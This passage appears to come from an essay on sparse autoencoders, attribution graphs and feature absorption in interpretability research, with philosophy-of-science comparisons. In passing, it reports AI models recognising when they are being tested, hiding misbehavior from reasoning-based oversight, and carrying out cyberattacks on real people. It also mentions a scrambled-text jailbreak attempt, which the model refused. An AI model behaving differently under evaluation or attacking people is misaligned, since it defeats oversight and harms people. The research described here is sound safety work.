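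### Latents that pile up on curves

Researchers call a curved representation, such as the circle for the days of the week, a feature manifold. A dictionary has no unit for a circle, so it has to cover the circle with many separate directions. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) asked how this affects a dictionary as it grows in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*.

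In their model, feature i occurs in a fraction pᵢ of inputs, and the dictionary devotes nᵢ of its N latents to it. The total loss is

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

where Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on feature i when it has nᵢ latents. For this to hold, each latent must serve only one feature and different features must lie at right angles. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real dictionaries violate both conditions.

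Suppose first that every feature is either present at a fixed strength or absent. One latent is then enough for each feature, so the best dictionary of N latents has one for each of the N most common features. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls off as i^−(1+α), where α measures how quickly features become rare, the total loss falls as N^−α, which is the kind of power law that researchers observe.

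Curved features behave differently. When Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points from a circle, each added latent let the others cover shorter arcs, and the loss kept falling until there were dozens of latents. They model the loss for such a feature as n^−β, where n is the number of latents and a small β means that the loss keeps falling slowly as latents are added.

The allocation is best when adding a latent to any feature would reduce the loss by the same amount. For feature i that reduction is proportional to pᵢnᵢ^(−(1+β)), so nᵢ has to be proportional to i^(−(1+α)/(1+β)). If β is larger than α, nᵢ declines slowly with i, and the number of features found grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary. If β is smaller than α, nᵢ declines so fast that the few most common features keep a fixed share of all the latents, however large the dictionary becomes. The number of features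 found then grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, using a thousand times as many latents yields about 160 times as many features.

A single curved feature can take up most of a dictionary's latents. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved, a dictionary with 100 million latents found 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents subdivided the curve.

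Nobody knows whether real dictionaries behave this way, because α and β are unknown for real networks. Michaud and colleagues give a reason for optimism. When they let a feature's strength vary as well as its position on the curve, which may be more realistic, the loss leveled off early and the SAEs did not devote large numbers of latents to that feature.

Their model still undermines the scaling law as evidence that larger dictionaries correct the idealization. The total loss follows a power law whether the dictionary is finding new features (with exponent α) or subdividing old ones (with exponent β), so a researcher can't tell from a smooth curve which is happening. Finding a rare feature restores something the smaller dictionary left out, whereas cutting a circle into shorter arcs improves the fit but keeps the false assumption that every feature is one-dimensional. Removing that assumption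 would require a dictionary whose units can be planes or curves.

### Two teams change their priorities

Anyone who defends a simplification as Galilean implies that someone will correct it later. Two of the teams best placed to correct the simplifications in feature dictionaries have turned to other work.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a move away from complete reverse engineering, meaning a full account of how a network computes its outputs. The team now chooses tasks related to the safety of advanced AI and judges methods by how well they perform on those tasks. One reason given was that models had begun to show behavior worth studying directly, such as recognizing when someone is testing them. Another was that progress toward complete reverse engineering had been disappointing, and dictionary learning in particular had a significant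 approximation error that showed "no signs of going away".

The team also doubted that the error was useful to measure. It had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, but could not say what a lower but still nonzero error meant for what SAEs could do. Tests on tasks were more informative. The researchers had predicted that classifiers built from a few SAE latents would generalize better to unfamiliar data, but for the most part they did not. SAEs were useful, however, for discovering things in a network that nobody had thought to look for.

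Anthropic's team followed a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the team's former goal as fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by decomposing them into interpretable components. The team has shifted its priorities toward research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but most of the stated reasons for the change concern urgency. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only that reasoning may miss misbehavior. There have also been incidents to investigate, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and computers.

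One tool Anthropic has since developed still aims to reconstruct activations, but without a sparse sum. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. This method replaces the linear description rather than correcting it, much as Schrödinger's theory replaced Bohr's orbits.

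Other researchers still hope for a fuller understanding but doubt that dictionaries were the right place to start. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire proposes, as a working hypothesis, that single neurons in modern networks are mostly legible and that the field misread the early evidence for superposition. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B estimated that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. If this holds up, researchers would have less need to correct their dictionaries, because they could study the network's own units.

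None of these decisions shows that correction is impossible. A team can stop working on a problem because something else is more urgent, and Google DeepMind says it can't rule out success with more time and investment. Promises of this kind can also remain unfulfilled for a long time. Physicists used the perturbation series of quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged particles, from 1949 without a proof that it converged, and Luo and Chua date the explanation of why the methods worked to the 1970s. But throughout that time the theory's predictions kept getting closer to experiment. Feature dictionaries have a weaker record, because one part of their error shrinks but the other hardly changes in the measurements by Engels and colleagues.

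DeepMind's researchers have in effect stopped relying on the promise that the simplifications can be removed. They suspect that networks contain some interpretable structure, which drives the main features of their behavior, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. They are willing to ignore the heuristics or limit their effect, and to accept an incomplete understanding. A researcher who takes this position doesn't need the residual to disappear, but does need evidence that its contents don't affect the behavior in question.

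## Error nodes as a record of what the features leave out

To judge whether a residual affects some behavior, researchers have to keep track of it. They can do this with an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps by which a language model arrives at its next word on one input. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's version, which gives every residual its own node, and applies it to a small 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

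### From a network to a graph

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and an attention pattern sets how much each position draws from each earlier one. An MLP then transforms each position separately. Both parts add their outputs to a running total. Before each part receives this total, the network normalizes it by dividing it by a number that reflects its size.

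Ameisen and colleagues first train a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder imitates a single MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The reconstructed output of the third MLP, for example, is

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the latent values at the first three layers and each D is a table of directions. This shortens the graph, because networks often pass the same information along through many layers. On a prompt that pairs capitals with countries, ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven latents that all stood for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into latents at the first layer.

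Replacing every MLP with its reconstruction gives a replacement model, which can run on any text. For the 18-layer model, the largest dictionary had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. The replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the test prompts. The prompts were fairly hard because the researchers excluded any that the original completed with more than 80 percent confidence. Errors also accumulate across layers, because each layer's latents are computed from a running total that earlier errors have distorted. For Haiku, the largest dictionary had an error of 21.7 percent with 235 latents active. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, an independent replication on GPT-2 small, reports 59 percent agreement.

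To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make two changes that remove the mismatch. They run the original network once, record its attention patterns and the numbers it divides by when normalizing, and hold these fixed. Then, at every layer and position, they subtract the reconstructed MLP output from the true one and add the difference back as a constant:

e = y − ŷ

The resulting local replacement model matches every activation and output of the original. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this match holds only on that prompt, because the constants are different for every input.

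With attention and normalization frozen, the input to each latent is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model, and each contribution becomes an edge in the graph. An edge from one latent to another is the first latent's value multiplied by a fixed weight. The edges into a latent add up exactly to its value before its threshold is applied. The full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it, typically keeping a tenth of the nodes and losing about 20 percent of the behavior explained.

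Each constant e appears in the graph as an error node. The node has outgoing edges because the missing part of an MLP's output affects later layers, just as the reconstructed part does. It has no incoming edges because nothing in the local replacement model computes it. It also has no label, since it is only a list of numbers left over from a subtraction.

### Scoring a graph by hand

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. To illustrate both, suppose a graph has three ordinary nodes (an input word, a latent and an output) and one error node. The latent receives 4 from the word and 1 from the error node, and the output receives 3 from the latent and −1 from the error node.

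Both calculations use the absolute values of each node's inputs and divide them by their total. The latent then gets 0.8 of its input from the word and 0.2 from the error node. The output gets 0.75 from the latent and 0.25 from the error node.

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from input words. The word's only route to the output has strength 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. The error node has a direct route of strength 0.25 and a route through the latent of strength 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, for a total of 0.40. The replacement score is therefore 0.60.

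The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that does not come from error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. That share is 0.75 for the output, which has a weight of 1, and 0.8 for the latent, which has a weight of 0.75:

(1 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.8) / 1.75 ≈ 0.77

Completeness is the more lenient score because it does not compound the small errors at each step of a path. If every node gets 80 percent of its input from words and latents, completeness is 0.8 however long the paths are. The replacement score is 0.64 if every path has two steps and 0.41 if every path has four.

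For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the largest cross-layer dictionary had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Ordinary transcoders with the same total number of latents had nearly the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes a newer training method that averaged 0.90 for completeness and 0.62 for replacement over 100 prompts. Even with this method, nearly two-fifths of the influence on the output starts at error nodes.

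Deleting the error node can raise the output, so a replacement score of 0.60 does not mean that the output would be 60 percent as strong without it. In the small example, the output's true total is 3 − 1 = 2. Without the error node, the latent's input drops from 5 to 4. If the latent's value falls in proportion, it sends 2.4 to the output instead of 3, and nothing is subtracted, so the output rises from 2 to 2.4.

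### What an exact total leaves open

Chemists can also make the ideal gas law exact by writing it as PV = ZnRT and choosing the compressibility factor Z so that the two sides are equal. Z measures how far a gas is from ideal, but its value alone doesn't show that two opposing effects produced the deviation.

An error node shows how large the distortion is and where it enters the calculation but, like Z, doesn't show what caused it. The dictionary may lack a latent for something the network represents, or it may have the latent but give it the wrong value. The error may also appear in a later layer than its source. If a cross-layer latent at layer 1 contributes the wrong thing to layer 5, the error appears at layer 5.

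In one example in *Circuit Tracing*, someone uses scrambled spelling and capitals to ask Haiku for password-stealing software, and Haiku refuses. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes. Latents related to refusal are active later in the graph, but the researchers could not trace what activated them.

An exact total also doesn't show that the rest of the graph is right. Suppose an MLP outputs 2u, where u measures how French a text is, and a transcoder has learned to output v, which measures how many accented letters the text has. On one prompt u is 3 and v is 5. The MLP outputs 6, the transcoder outputs 5 and the error node supplies the missing 1. If we remove the accents but keep the text in French, the MLP still outputs 6, while the local replacement model outputs only the 1 from the error node.

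Goodfire looked for this kind of disagreement in a task whose mechanism researchers already partly understood. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small has to continue with a number above 11. Earlier work had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress years before it, whatever the starting year is. Goodfire found latents that also respond to larger numbers in a sequence. But the most influential one promoted high numbers, especially those above 60, with no clear dependence on the starting year, so it could promote 62 even after 1790. Goodfire could not say why, but one possible reason is that the measure covers each latent alone, while the network combines many.

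A more general test is to disturb both models in the same way and compare their responses. Ameisen and colleagues changed a latent's value in the local replacement model, made the corresponding change in the original model, and measured the effects at later layers. One layer later, the two effects had a normalized squared error of about 0.4 and a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Two effects of equal size pointing about 37 degrees apart would give the same figures.

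The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The match in the direction of the effect gradually worsened, and the size could be badly wrong, perhaps because the local replacement model does not recompute the normalization. Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better and so leave smaller error nodes, but in this test they did not make the replacement respond more like the original. They did slightly worse on direction and worse on size.

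The graphs did better at showing which latents affect which others. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching off the first latent in the original network. That is good enough to suggest hypotheses, which is how Ameisen and colleagues mostly use the graphs.

The mismatch may arise partly because the residual changes when researchers intervene. An activation is the sum of its reconstruction and its residual, so any change in the activation is the sum of the changes in both. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) studied pairs of SAEs on consecutive layers of small Pythia models. These SAEs keep only the highest-scoring latents active. Setting one latent to zero changed which latents were active at the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases. A standard attribution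 graph leaves out these changes because it holds the original set of active latents fixed.

Li then built a graph that selects the active latents again after the intervention. On one pair of SAEs, this cut the median error in the predicted latent values from 0.739 to 0.121. Yet when Li put those values back into the network, they predicted its choice between singular and plural verbs less accurately than the standard graph's values did. The latents that had switched on or off added up to a larger change than the one that occurred in the network. The residual must therefore have changed too, offsetting the excess, so a constant error term is correct only when there is no intervention.

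### Whether the residual is noise

In 2024 Wes Gurnee tested whether the residual in GPT-2 small behaves like random noise. Gurnee replaced an activation with its SAE reconstruction, then with a random point at the same distance from the original, and compared how much each replacement changed the network's predictions. For SAEs trained on the running total, the reconstruction changed the predictions about two to four and a half times as much as the random point did, and Gurnee called the SAE errors "pathological".

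Gurnee's comparison with random errors put SAEs at a disadvantage, because activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, while a random direction is spread evenly over all of them. If a network used only 10 of 100 dimensions, a random error would on average have a tenth of its squared length in those 10. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, therefore used a different baseline. They generated pairs of artificial activations with the same average and pattern of variation as real ones, and used the difference between the two as the direction of the error. At layer 6, errors in these directions changed the predictions about as much as SAE errors did. The gap varied considerably between layers but was generally smaller than Gurnee's.

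With this correction, SAE errors no longer seem unusually harmful, but they aren't harmless. On the linear view, the difference between two activations is a mixture of the network's own features, so an SAE error is about as disruptive as an equally large random mixture of those features.

The residual also falls in predictable places. According to *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, larger SAEs mostly reconstruct the same passages poorly as smaller ones do, which would be surprising if each dictionary simply added its own noise. The nonlinear part of the residual, which hardly shrinks in larger dictionaries, also worsens the network's predictions in proportion to its size, so researchers can't dismiss it as inert. However, *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that the network responds almost identically when an activation is gradually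 moved toward a real activation or toward that activation's reconstruction, with only a small systematic shift between the two.

The size of a residual doesn't reliably indicate how much it affects a network's predictions. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in each MLP of Google's Gemma 3 4B and passed their output through a learned linear map. This reconstruction left a much larger residual than a transcoder's, but it changed the network's predictions less. They had trained the map partly to preserve those predictions, which may have given the neurons an advantage. They conclude that some of the structure transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behavior.

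### Omissions without an error node

The local replacement model copies its attention patterns from the original model, so they add nothing to any error node. A graph could therefore have a replacement score of 1 and still leave out the most important step.

Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". Their graph has edges from the first "Sally" to the output but does not show why the network attended to that word. The likely reason is that "Sally" followed "Aunt" earlier, and the network finds such matches through attention. Similarly, when Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II with "B", the graph traces the answer to the letter B in the list of options but not to anything that identifies 1945 as correct. The researchers call their graphs "essentially useless"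 in cases like these. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) list the same limitation in *circuit-tracer*, an open-source program for building such graphs.

On the original prompt, freezing attention is only an abstraction, because the graph uses the true attention pattern and leaves out how it was computed. Freezing becomes an idealization when a researcher uses the graph to predict the effect of switching off a latent, since the prediction assumes that attention would stay the same. Ameisen and colleagues also froze attention in the original network during their perturbation tests, so the similarity of 0.8 does not reflect any error from this assumption.

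The graphs also omit inactive latents, and again no error node marks the omission. Haiku has latents that lead it to say it can't answer a question, and latents for familiar names suppress them. When someone asks about Michael Jordan, Haiku answers partly because the "can't answer" latents are off, but the graph shows only latents that are on. The researchers found the suppressed latents by comparing that prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, where they stayed active.

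## Feature absorption and hedging as distortions made by the training objective

A dictionary can reconstruct an activation perfectly and still describe it incorrectly, and this mistake does not appear in any error node. Training can even favor a wrong dictionary over the right one, producing a false description that no researcher chose.

### Assumptions and artifacts

Suppose a student slides the block from the earlier example down its slope, where μ is 0.02, and uses the frictionless formula, a = g sin θ, to calculate g. At 30 degrees the block accelerates at 4.74 m/s², so the student gets 9.47 m/s² for g instead of 9.81. At 2 degrees it accelerates at 0.146 m/s², and the student gets 4.2 m/s².

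The student's calculation gave 4.2 for g because g was the only number that could change to make up for the missing friction. The frictionless surface is an idealizing assumption that the student chose, whereas the wrong value of g is an artifact of fitting a model that contains that assumption.

Artifacts don't meet Mäki's definition of an idealization, because nobody introduces them on purpose. But a student who keeps using the frictionless formula after learning of the error chooses it deliberately, and may be right to. The formula multiplies the true g by 1 − μ/tan θ, so a student who knows μ can divide by that factor and get 9.81 on either slope. The distortion is tolerable because the student knows its direction and size and can correct for it. We can hold the artifacts of SAE training to the same standard.

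### How absorption lowers the loss

Let the orthogonal unit vectors s and w be a network's directions for "starts with S" and "the word *short*". The relevant part of the activation is s on most words that start with S, and s + w on "short".

A dictionary with one latent along s and another along w rebuilds s + w exactly, with both latents at 1. The L1 penalty, which sums the latents' values, is then 2λ. If the second latent instead points along the unit vector (s + w)/√2, it rebuilds s + w on its own with a value of √2, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ. The reduction is larger in an SAE that limits the number of active latents, because one latent is active instead of two.

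The general latent now has to be inactive on "short", because the merged latent already supplies all of s. If the general latent were active at c, it would add c² to the squared error and λc to the penalty. The encoder can keep it inactive by taking the activation's dot product with s − w, which is 1 on other S-words and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short". Training can reach this arrangement in small steps. When the second latent supplies half of s on "short", the penalty is 1.62λ, already below 2λ.

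Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect feature absorption and proved a version of the result in which the merged direction can have a length greater than one. The penalty then falls from 2λ to λ. They also trained an SAE with four latents on four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAE merged the two on their shared inputs but did not merge the other two features. If the general feature varied in strength, its latent stayed weakly active, at 0.22 instead of 1.00.

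Absorption is easy to overlook because it changes the general latent's encoder but leaves its decoder direction exactly s. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) notes that using the same weights for encoder and decoder can therefore prevent absorption. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found that even without a hierarchy of features, a latent can have the right direction and still be inactive when its feature is present. In a small artificial network, two features pointed in opposite directions and the SAE gave them a single latent. Its direction matched both almost perfectly, apart from the sign, but it was active for only one.

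### Absorption in a language model

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real networks using a task with known answers, naming the first letter of a word. They ran it mainly on Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model. For each letter, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations and found the SAE latent that best matched the probe. No SAE's latents classified words as well as the probes did.

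One latent looked like a detector for words that start with S, but it was inactive on "short". A latent that responds to variants of the word "short" was active instead. Its direction overlapped only slightly with that of the "starts with S" probe (a cosine similarity of 0.12, about a fifth of the first latent's), but its value was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Switching it off changed the model's answer far more than switching off any other latent. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the latent.

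To turn this case into a general test, they collected words that the probe classified correctly but on which all the main latents for the letter were inactive. They then estimated how much each latent contributed to the correct answer on these words. They counted a word as a case of absorption if one latent contributed much more than any other and its direction overlapped with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

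Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and the rate was higher in larger and sparser dictionaries. The measured rates are probably too low, since the test misses cases where several latents absorb the feature together or the main latent stays weakly active. The test also fails beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because the model has already moved the first-letter information to another position in the text.

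### Hedging in dictionaries that are too small

Absorption happens when a dictionary has a latent for each feature. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied what happens when it has too few latents. Suppose 30 percent of inputs contain s alone, 10 percent contain s + w, and the rest contain neither. Suppose also that the dictionary has a single latent that uses the same direction for its encoder and decoder.

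If the latent points along s, it reconstructs the input perfectly when s occurs alone but misses w when both occur, for an average squared error of 0.100. Turning it about 17 degrees toward w, to 0.957s + 0.290w, raises the error from 0 to 0.084 when s occurs alone but lowers it from 1 to 0.445 when both occur. The average falls to 0.3 × 0.084 + 0.1 × 0.445 ≈ 0.070, so training to minimize squared error favors the mixture.

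The training objective favors the mixed latent only because it reconstructs the inputs better. The sparsity penalty slightly favors the pure latent, since each would be active on the same 40 percent of inputs and the mixed one has a slightly higher average value (0.412 against 0.400). *Feature Hedging* reports the same result, with loss curves that have their minimum in the same place with and without the penalty. The effect is similar to omitted-variable bias in statistics, in which leaving a relevant variable out of a regression makes the coefficients of variables correlated with it change to compensate.

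Hedging can occur without a hierarchy if the features are correlated. If w tends to occur when s is absent, the latent includes a negative amount of w. If the two features tend to occur together but w sometimes occurs alone, a strong L1 penalty can prevent hedging, because a mixed latent would also be active on inputs that contain only w. When the features were independent, the latent contained none of w, but the fixed offset b included part of it.

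To measure hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE, trained it further and gave the original SAE the same extra training. They then checked how far the old latents' decoder directions had shifted along the new latents' directions, compared with random directions. The shift was much larger in small dictionaries than in large ones, but it was above the random level in every SAE they tested, the largest of which had 65,536 latents. In one trial, a single new latent responded to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly to link style sheets.

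### Too few active latents

A dictionary can have enough latents and still mix features if too few latents may be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) created artificial activations from 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all the features. An SAE with an L0 of 5 mixed correlated features in every latent and had an average squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had a higher error, 4.88, at the same L0. In a smaller example with a true L0 of 2, they started an SAE with an L0 of 1.8 at the correct solution, and training moved it away.

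Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity. In this experiment, they would have rejected the correct dictionary on that basis. Luo and Chua count a shrinking gap in a model's favor, but here a smaller gap came with a worse description of the features.

Too high an L0 also produces mixtures, though many latents remain correct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a suitable L0 for real models by measuring how much a dictionary's directions overlap on average. In their artificial data, this overlap was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers built from a few latents also worked best near that value. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

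### Nested dictionaries

Adding latents reduces hedging but creates more opportunities for absorption. Matryoshka SAEs are an attempt to avoid this tradeoff. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 also have to reconstruct the activation on their own, as do three larger groups, each containing the one before.

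In the "short" example, suppose λ = 0.4, the general latent is in the inner dictionary, and the specific latent is only in the full dictionary. An ordinary SAE's loss on "short" is 0.57 with absorption and 0.80 without, so its training objective favors absorption. A Matryoshka SAE adds the losses of both dictionaries. Without absorption, the inner dictionary reconstructs s but not w, so its loss is 1.40 and the total is 2.20. With absorption, no latent in the inner dictionary is active on "short", so it reconstructs neither feature and its loss is 2. The total is then 2.57, so the Matryoshka objective favors the solution without absorption.

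On Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 40, the nested dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard one. It explained 70 percent of the variance, compared with 72 percent for the standard dictionary, and took about 50 percent longer to train. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that problems like absorption are "artifacts of myopic training objectives" and not fundamental limits of SAEs.

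They are right that a different objective can remove most absorption, but this one causes hedging because the inner dictionary is small. In the example, the general latent would turn toward w, as the single latent did earlier. *Feature Hedging* proposes giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. Absorption subtracts some of w from the general latent's encoder and hedging adds some, so with the right weight the two can cancel. In an artificial example with one general and three specific features, a weight of 0.25 gave a nearly perfect dictionary. On Gemma, Matryoshka SAEs that gave each dictionary 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one did better than both standard and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several tests. But the right weight differs between features, so one setting can't cancel the two effects for every feature.

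### Which distortions users can correct

Shrinkage, the lowering of latent values by the L1 penalty, comes closest to the standard set by the student's slope. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) credits the statistician Robert Tibshirani with first describing the effect in 1996. If a single latent would have the value m without the penalty, minimizing (m − a)² + λa gives a = m − λ/2, or zero if m is below λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a value of 1 drops to 0.8, as in the earlier example, and a value of 0.3 drops to 0.1. Multiplying every value by the same factor can't undo this, because the penalty subtracts a fixed amount. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (2024) likewise warns that simple rescaling may not remove the bias.

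A better correction keeps the same latents active and refits their values without the penalty. When Bal did this with an SAE trained on a small artificial network, the values rose by 22.5 percent on average and the squared error fell by 91 percent. In an SAE that keeps only the k largest latents and has no penalty, refitting left the average value almost unchanged. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* corrects the values during training by applying the penalty only to the part of the encoder that decides which latents are active. Refitting can't restore latents that the penalty has switched off, but users know the direction of the remaining error and can avoid most of it.

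Users can correct a badly chosen L0 only roughly. The overlap measure can show that L0 is far too low, but its minimum is sometimes too broad to identify a best value. The best L0 also seems to depend on the task. In Gemma's first 13 layers, single latents for first letters worked best at an L0 of 25 to 50, well below the 200 that suited classifiers on a wider range of tasks. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also suspect that a single L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others.

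Absorption also has a known direction (general latents miss specific cases), but its size is harder to establish. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when merging a family of related features into one shared latent lowers the training loss, given a penalty of λ for each active latent. Suppose k members of the family are active and the shared latent misses a part of size α from each. Separate latents add kλ to the loss and the shared latent adds λ + kα², so merging gives the lower loss when λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). In all 30 artificial settings they tested, the switch to merging occurred within 15 percent of the predicted value. Nobody has a list of a real network's feature families from which to read off k and α.

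Absorption moves information without destroying it. On "short", the merged latent contributes √2 × 1/√2 = 1 along s, which is what the general latent should have contributed. A researcher who knows s can therefore recover this information by adding up all the active latents' contributions along s. But a researcher who can find s with labeled examples already has a probe, and the probes outperformed the latents. When researchers use SAEs for discovery, as Google DeepMind's team recommends, they have no labels to help them check for absorption.

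Hedging fails the standard most clearly because the amount and sign of the mixing depend on how a latent's feature correlates with features missing from the dictionary, and users don't know what those features are. They therefore can't tell how distorted the latent is, just as a student who doesn't know the friction coefficient can't tell how far off their estimate of g is.

### Features that the toy models take for granted

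All of these calculations start from a list of true features. *Sparse but Wrong* states that its artificial data follow the linear representation hypothesis by construction. A critic can therefore object that a "wrong" latent merely differs from the features the researchers put in. If a real network had no separate feature for "starts with S" when it read "short", the merged latent would describe the network correctly. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a set of examples, so the inputs that activate any latent form a concept whether or not people have a word for it. By that definition, even an unusual set such as "S-words other than *short*" is a concept.

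The objection doesn't undermine the toy models, because they test the conditional claim that if a network did consist of sparse linear features, an SAE would find them. This claim is false when the features form a hierarchy, or when they are correlated and outnumber the SAE's latents. Researchers can show this without believing that any real network consists of sparse linear features.

The objection is stronger against the claim that dictionaries trained on real networks are distorted. Chanin and colleagues have independent evidence for first letters, because they trained their probes on the model's activations without using a dictionary. The "short" latent affected the model's answer through the same direction that marks other S-words, which suggests that the model uses a shared feature. The measurements of hedging in language models lack a comparable check. They show that old latents change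 when new ones are added to the dictionary, but this corrects the old latents only if the new ones match features of the network.

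## Minimalist idealization and the features that make a difference

Chanin and colleagues could tell that the "short" latent carried first-letter information because switching it off changed the model's answer. Philosophers who defend minimalist idealization use a similar check to decide what a scientific model may leave out or misdescribe. Researchers who no longer expect to remove the simplifications in their dictionaries need one too.

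### Factors that can be dropped

Strevens (2011), in *Depth*, starts from the common view that to explain an event is to describe how it was caused. A full causal history contains endless detail, so Strevens keeps only the factors that make a difference to whether the event occurs. To find these difference-makers, we start with an argument whose premises describe causes and laws and whose conclusion is the explanandum, the event to be explained. We remove a premise or make it vaguer, and restore the detail only if the conclusion no longer follows. We repeat this until we can't remove any more detail without losing the conclusion.

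Weatherson, in *Explanation, Idealisation and the Goldilocks Problem*, illustrates this with Sam, who is vomiting after eating a carton of raw eggs bought at midday. The explanation can omit the time of purchase. But we could also weaken the premise to "Sam ate a carton of raw eggs or drank a bottle of vodka", and the vomiting would still follow. Strevens rules this out by requiring the causal processes that fit an explanation to form a connected range. Eating different amounts of egg meets this requirement, but nothing connects eating eggs to drinking vodka. An explanation that cites a polysemantic neuron, such as the one that responded to both academic citations and Korean text, has much the same defect. This is a reason to prefer latents, provided that they do separate the cases.

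Strevens treats idealizations as false statements about factors that make no difference to what is being explained. The usual explanation of Boyle's law, which says that a gas's pressure is inversely proportional to its volume, assumes that molecules are infinitely small and never collide. Real molecules collide, but the collisions make no difference to whether the gas obeys the law. Physicists could leave collisions out of the explanation, but by explicitly denying them, they show that collisions are unimportant.

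Strevens also reads the "zero" in an idealization loosely, as we read "Brazil is triangular". In Weatherson's example, four gas stations at one intersection always charge the same price. An economist explains this by assuming, among other things, that drivers can find out the prices at no cost. On this reading, the assumption means that the cost is in a range that includes zero, and how wide the range is depends on what is being explained. The small cost of checking prices makes no difference to whether the prices match, but it helps explain why the stations put up such large price signs, which are there to reduce it.

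### Models that distort what matters

The standard objection to Strevens is that successful models often misdescribe difference-makers too. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* makes this objection, and *Models Don't Decompose That Way* attributes the problem to the assumption that a real system can be divided into the parts that matter and the parts that don't.

Strevens has a partial reply, which Potochnik describes and criticizes in *Explanation and Understanding*. The other planets pull on Mars and so make a difference to its exact orbit. Strevens allows an explanation to omit them anyway, giving up a little accuracy for generality, and holds that the omitted factors add nothing to our understanding of the orbit. Potochnik objects that they sometimes do add to it. If we ask why Mars has its exact orbit given the sun's pull, the answer is the pull of the other planets.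 Potochnik would therefore let the interests of the person asking decide which causes count as background.

With that amendment, the reply works for small factors, but only if we can separate them from the rest. The latents in a dictionary may not be separable, since Li found that switching off one latent can change both the other latents and the residual.

### Caricatures and classes of systems

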